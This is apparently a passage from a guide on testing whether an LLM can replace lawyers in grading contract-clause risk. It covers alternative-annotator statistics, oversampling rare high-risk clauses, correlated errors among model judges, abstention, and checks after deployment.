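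In this invented example, the model and all three lawyers give the same grade on 58 of the 100 clauses. On 26, the model and two of the lawyers give the same grade, and the third lawyer gives a different one. On the other 16, the three lawyers give the same grade and the model gives a different one.

| Lawyer left out | Model does better | Lawyer does better | Tie | Model passes if ε = 0.2 | Model passes if ε = 0.1 |
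|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 16 | 70 | Yes | No |
| B | 10 | 16 | 74 | Yes | No |
| C | 2 | 16 | 82 | No | No |

The model passes against a lawyer if the data support this condition:

ρ_h − ρ_f < ε

Here ρ_h is the share of clauses on which the lawyer does at least as well as the model, ρ_f is the share on which the model does at least as well as the lawyer, and ε is the allowance. For lawyer A, the difference is 0.86 − 0.84 = 0.02. A t-test then checks whether the difference is far enough below ε to rule out chance:

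t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where d is the difference, s is the standard deviation of the clause-by-clause differences and n is the number of clauses. For A, with ε at 0.2, t is (0.02 − 0.20) / 0.055 = −3.3, which is a clear pass. The procedure uses a stricter cut-off than the usual 5% because it runs one test for each lawyer.

The model's winning rate is the share of lawyers against whom it passes, and it needs a rate of at least 0.5. Here the rate is 2/3 when the allowance, ε, is 0.2 and zero when ε is 0.1, so the choice of ε determines whether the model passes. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled graders and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more. A larger ε makes the test easier to pass, although Nagl and colleagues call 0.2 the stricter setting.

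The model can pass even if it disagrees with all three lawyers on 16 clauses where they were unanimous. A team should read those clauses before accepting the result, because the model may have graded dangerous ones as safe. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) supports reporting such items separately. It groups items by how closely human raters agree and compares the model with a rater left out of the reference. GPT-4-turbo's ratings of software summaries fell significantly below that human baseline even where the raters agreed most.

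### When there are few experts

With three lawyers, the winning rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the result for one lawyer can determine whether the model passes. If B had been as hard to beat as C, the model would have failed. Grading 1,000 clauses instead of 100 would measure these three lawyers more precisely, but it wouldn't show how the model compares with a fourth.

The German exam study had five reviewers, but each graded only 7 to 21 solutions, well below the 50 to 100 that Calderon and colleagues recommend. The small samples help explain the wide interval around the study's winning rate of 0.60. A model can also pass the test more easily when it is compared with careless human graders, so a team should report how well its lawyers agree.

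A model can also pass without judging the items if one grade dominates the sample. In one set of summary ratings, the experts' majority grade was 5 for 89% of items, so a model that always answered 5 would pass because it would usually tie. Calderon and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to items with rarer majority grades. If the lawyers grade 70 of 100 clauses low, 20 medium and 10 high, the weights are 1.43, 5 and 10, so each level counts equally. The weighting reduces precision, because by their formula the weighted sample is equivalent to only about 55 equally weighted clauses.

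*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that suits a busy legal department better, because different lawyers can grade different clauses as long as each clause gets at least three grades. The test repeatedly draws three human grades for each clause, replaces one with the model's and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the lawyers' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha can fall no lower than 0.56.

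In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the graders that were more accurate than the humans and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On real data, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. None of the tasks was contract grading. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because random grades can pass when agreement is below 0.1. A model can also pass while missing a minority view, such as the strict examiner's in the Thai study.

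### Enough dangerous clauses

A model can pass either test and still miss rare, serious risks. Suppose it catches all 60 high-risk clauses in a sample. If it missed 5% of such clauses in general, it would still catch all 60 with a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The highest miss rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

where p is the miss rate and n is the number of high-risk clauses.

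| High-risk clauses, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of clauses gives nearly the same answer for all but the smallest samples. If the grader misses one clause, the sample needs 93 high-risk clauses instead of 60 to keep the limit at 5%.

A random sample rarely contains 60 high-risk clauses. If 2% of a company's clauses are high-risk, 200 random clauses will include about four. Finding 60 would take about 3,000 clauses, and three lawyers grading every clause would have to produce 9,000 grades in total.

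The team should oversample high-risk clauses, collecting more of them than a random draw would include. It can take them from past disputes, drafts its lawyers refused to sign and the other side's templates, but not from clauses the model itself has flagged. The lawyers should grade them mixed in with ordinary clauses, without knowing which are which. The sample should draw on several templates, because sixty copies of one template's indemnity clause provide much less evidence than sixty different clauses.

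### Which grades should send a clause to a lawyer?

Suppose the sample contains 60 clauses that the lawyers grade 4 for exposure and 140 that they grade lower. The table compares three rules, with results for the sample and estimates for a portfolio of 10,000 clauses, 200 of them high-risk.

| A lawyer reads clauses the model grades | High-risk clauses missed, of 60 | Other clauses read, of 140 | Clauses read, of 10,000 | High-risk clauses missed, of 200 |
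|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 440 | 40 |
| 3 or 4 | 3 | 20 | 1,590 | 10 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 0 | 70 | 5,100 | 0 |

The middle rule cuts the reading by 84%, but with three misses in 60, its true miss rate could be about 12%, which would mean missing 25 clauses in the portfolio. Even the last rule could miss about ten. Whether the extra 3,510 clauses are worth reading depends on how much one missed clause could cost.

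Because high-risk clauses were oversampled for the test, the model's warnings will be right less often in use. Under the middle rule, 57 of the 77 clauses sent to a lawyer from the sample are high-risk (74%), compared with 190 of the 1,590 sent from the portfolio (12%). Lawyers who expect 74% of the warnings to be right may lose patience with the model.

A rule chosen because it did well on these 200 clauses will probably do slightly worse on others. The sixth step therefore needs new contracts that include enough high-risk clauses, preferably from other counterparties and templates. Before running this test, the team should fix the model, prompt, rubric, reading rule and pass mark. If the model fails, the team can use those contracts to help rewrite the prompt, but it will then need different ones to repeat the final test.

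### Remedies for a grader that falls short

Model calls are cheap compared with lawyers' time. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran 129,770 grading calls for $236.69, or less than a fifth of a cent each. Calls that include a long contract would cost more.

| Method | Model calls for 1,000 clauses | Extra work for lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| One grade per clause | 1,000 | None |
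| Four yes-or-no questions, asked separately | 4,000 | Writing the questions |
| Panel of three models | 3,000 | Checking each model's errors |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 1,000 longer calls | Choosing and grading the examples |
| Abstention unless five runs agree | 5,000 | Reading every clause without a unanimous grade |

Splitting a grade into smaller yes-or-no questions often makes models agree more with one another. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical research questions, found that a fixed checklist raised the correlation between model judges from 0.35 to 0.82, but it did not measure agreement with human experts.

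The closest legal evidence comes from *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025), in which lawyers and models checked predictions of Korean court decisions issue by issue. Two groups of lawyers agreed with an alpha of 0.87, and the GPT and Gemini judges agreed with the lawyers with an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74. The models agreed with one another more when they checked issue by issue than when they gave a single score from 0 to 10, but the study doesn't show whether they also moved closer to the lawyers. The researchers examined the errors of one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found it too lenient because it accepted legal concepts that only resembled the right ones.

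A clearer rubric can also make models agree more with each other without bringing them closer to experts. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most. For news summaries, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change.

Splitting a judgment into parts can reduce accuracy. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), judging an answer as a whole was 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate than splitting it on one dataset and 2 to 7 points more accurate on another, but splitting did at least as well on a third. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), detailed instructions helped a model match medical experts on correctness but not on relevance. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also found that checklists don't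 always help.

Splitting contract grades into separate criteria is therefore useful more for showing where the model and a lawyer differ than for improving accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* follows earlier advice to judge each criterion separately, because a grader's judgment of one quality can influence its grades for others.

A panel of different models helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were asked to choose the better of two chatbot answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, if two models are each wrong 8% of the time, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

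This formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models, it gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.56, or 1.8. Using different companies' models didn't solve the problem, because models from different providers shared errors about as much as Google's models did with one another.

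*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar problem with nine models that judged whether one sentence followed from another. Together, they provided only as much information as 2.2 independent judges. On one dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On another, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. Better ways of combining the votes recovered little of the loss, because they couldn't make the votes more independent.

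**Worked examples.** Calderon and colleagues found that adding four graded examples to the prompt helped nearly all of the models they tested in 2025. In newer results from Omar and colleagues, models passed in 35.3% of combinations with examples and 37.3% without them. The effect varied by model. With examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from passing on 65% of datasets to 80%, while GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 41% to 29%. Examples take little effort to try, but they must come from outside the test sample, and the team should check that they don't shift the model's other grades towards the grades in the examples.

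A model abstains when it leaves a clause to a lawyer instead of grading it. Low confidence or disagreement between runs or models can trigger this. In Kohli's data, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and the shared answer was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the panel overall. Abstaining whenever the models disagreed would have left the other 681 items to a person, and 29 of the unanimous answers were still wrong.

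For borderline clauses, the best remedy seems to be to have the model abstain and pass the clause to a lawyer, who is less likely to make the mistakes that models share. To find mistakes that every run or model repeats, the team needs to compare the models' grades with the lawyers' reference grades. The comparison should show a pattern, such as a misread exception, that the team can correct by changing the rubric.

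### After the grader goes into use

The team should test each new version of a model as a new grader. It should run the old and new versions on the same clauses, including all the high-risk ones, and have lawyers read every clause whose grade changes. Some grades will change by chance, so the team should also run the old version twice to see how often that happens. If the team keeps adjusting the prompt to suit these clauses, it also needs to test on fresh ones.

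Changes in the surrounding software can also affect a grader's output. Han and Kim replaced one of their planned judges, a Gemini model, after its output failed a format check. They later found that the service's batch-processing system had not enforced the required format. The retest should therefore use the same service, settings and document-processing steps as the live tool.

Lawyers may also defer to the model's grade. No user study seems to have measured how often they accept a wrong risk grade for a contract clause, but the effect could be large. Suppose a model misses 10% of high-risk clauses, and a lawyer reading without its help would also miss 10%, independently. Together they would miss 1%. If the lawyer accepts 70% of the model's wrong low grades without reading the clauses carefully, together they would miss 0.10 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10), or 7.3%.

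A team can measure how much the model's grades influence lawyers by showing them on a random half of the test clauses and hiding them on the rest. The team should include some grades it knows are wrong, and check afterwards that nobody relies on them. In daily work, lawyers could record their own grade before seeing the model's, at least for clauses that could cause a large loss. Otherwise, high agreement may only reflect lawyers copying the model.

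Lawyers should also check some clauses that the model graded as low risk. Otherwise the only errors the team sees will be false alarms, and it may make the grader more lenient without noticing that it now misses dangerous clauses more often.

Random checks of clauses with low grades can detect a serious failure but will often miss a small one. Under the middle rule in the portfolio example, lawyers leave 8,410 clauses unread, about ten of them high-risk. A random check of 300 would miss all ten about 70% of the time. But if the model misread a common new template and 5% of the unread clauses were high-risk, the same check would find about 15. The team can add targeted checks of large contracts and unfamiliar templates, but it should keep the random ones because the model may also fail in unexpected places.
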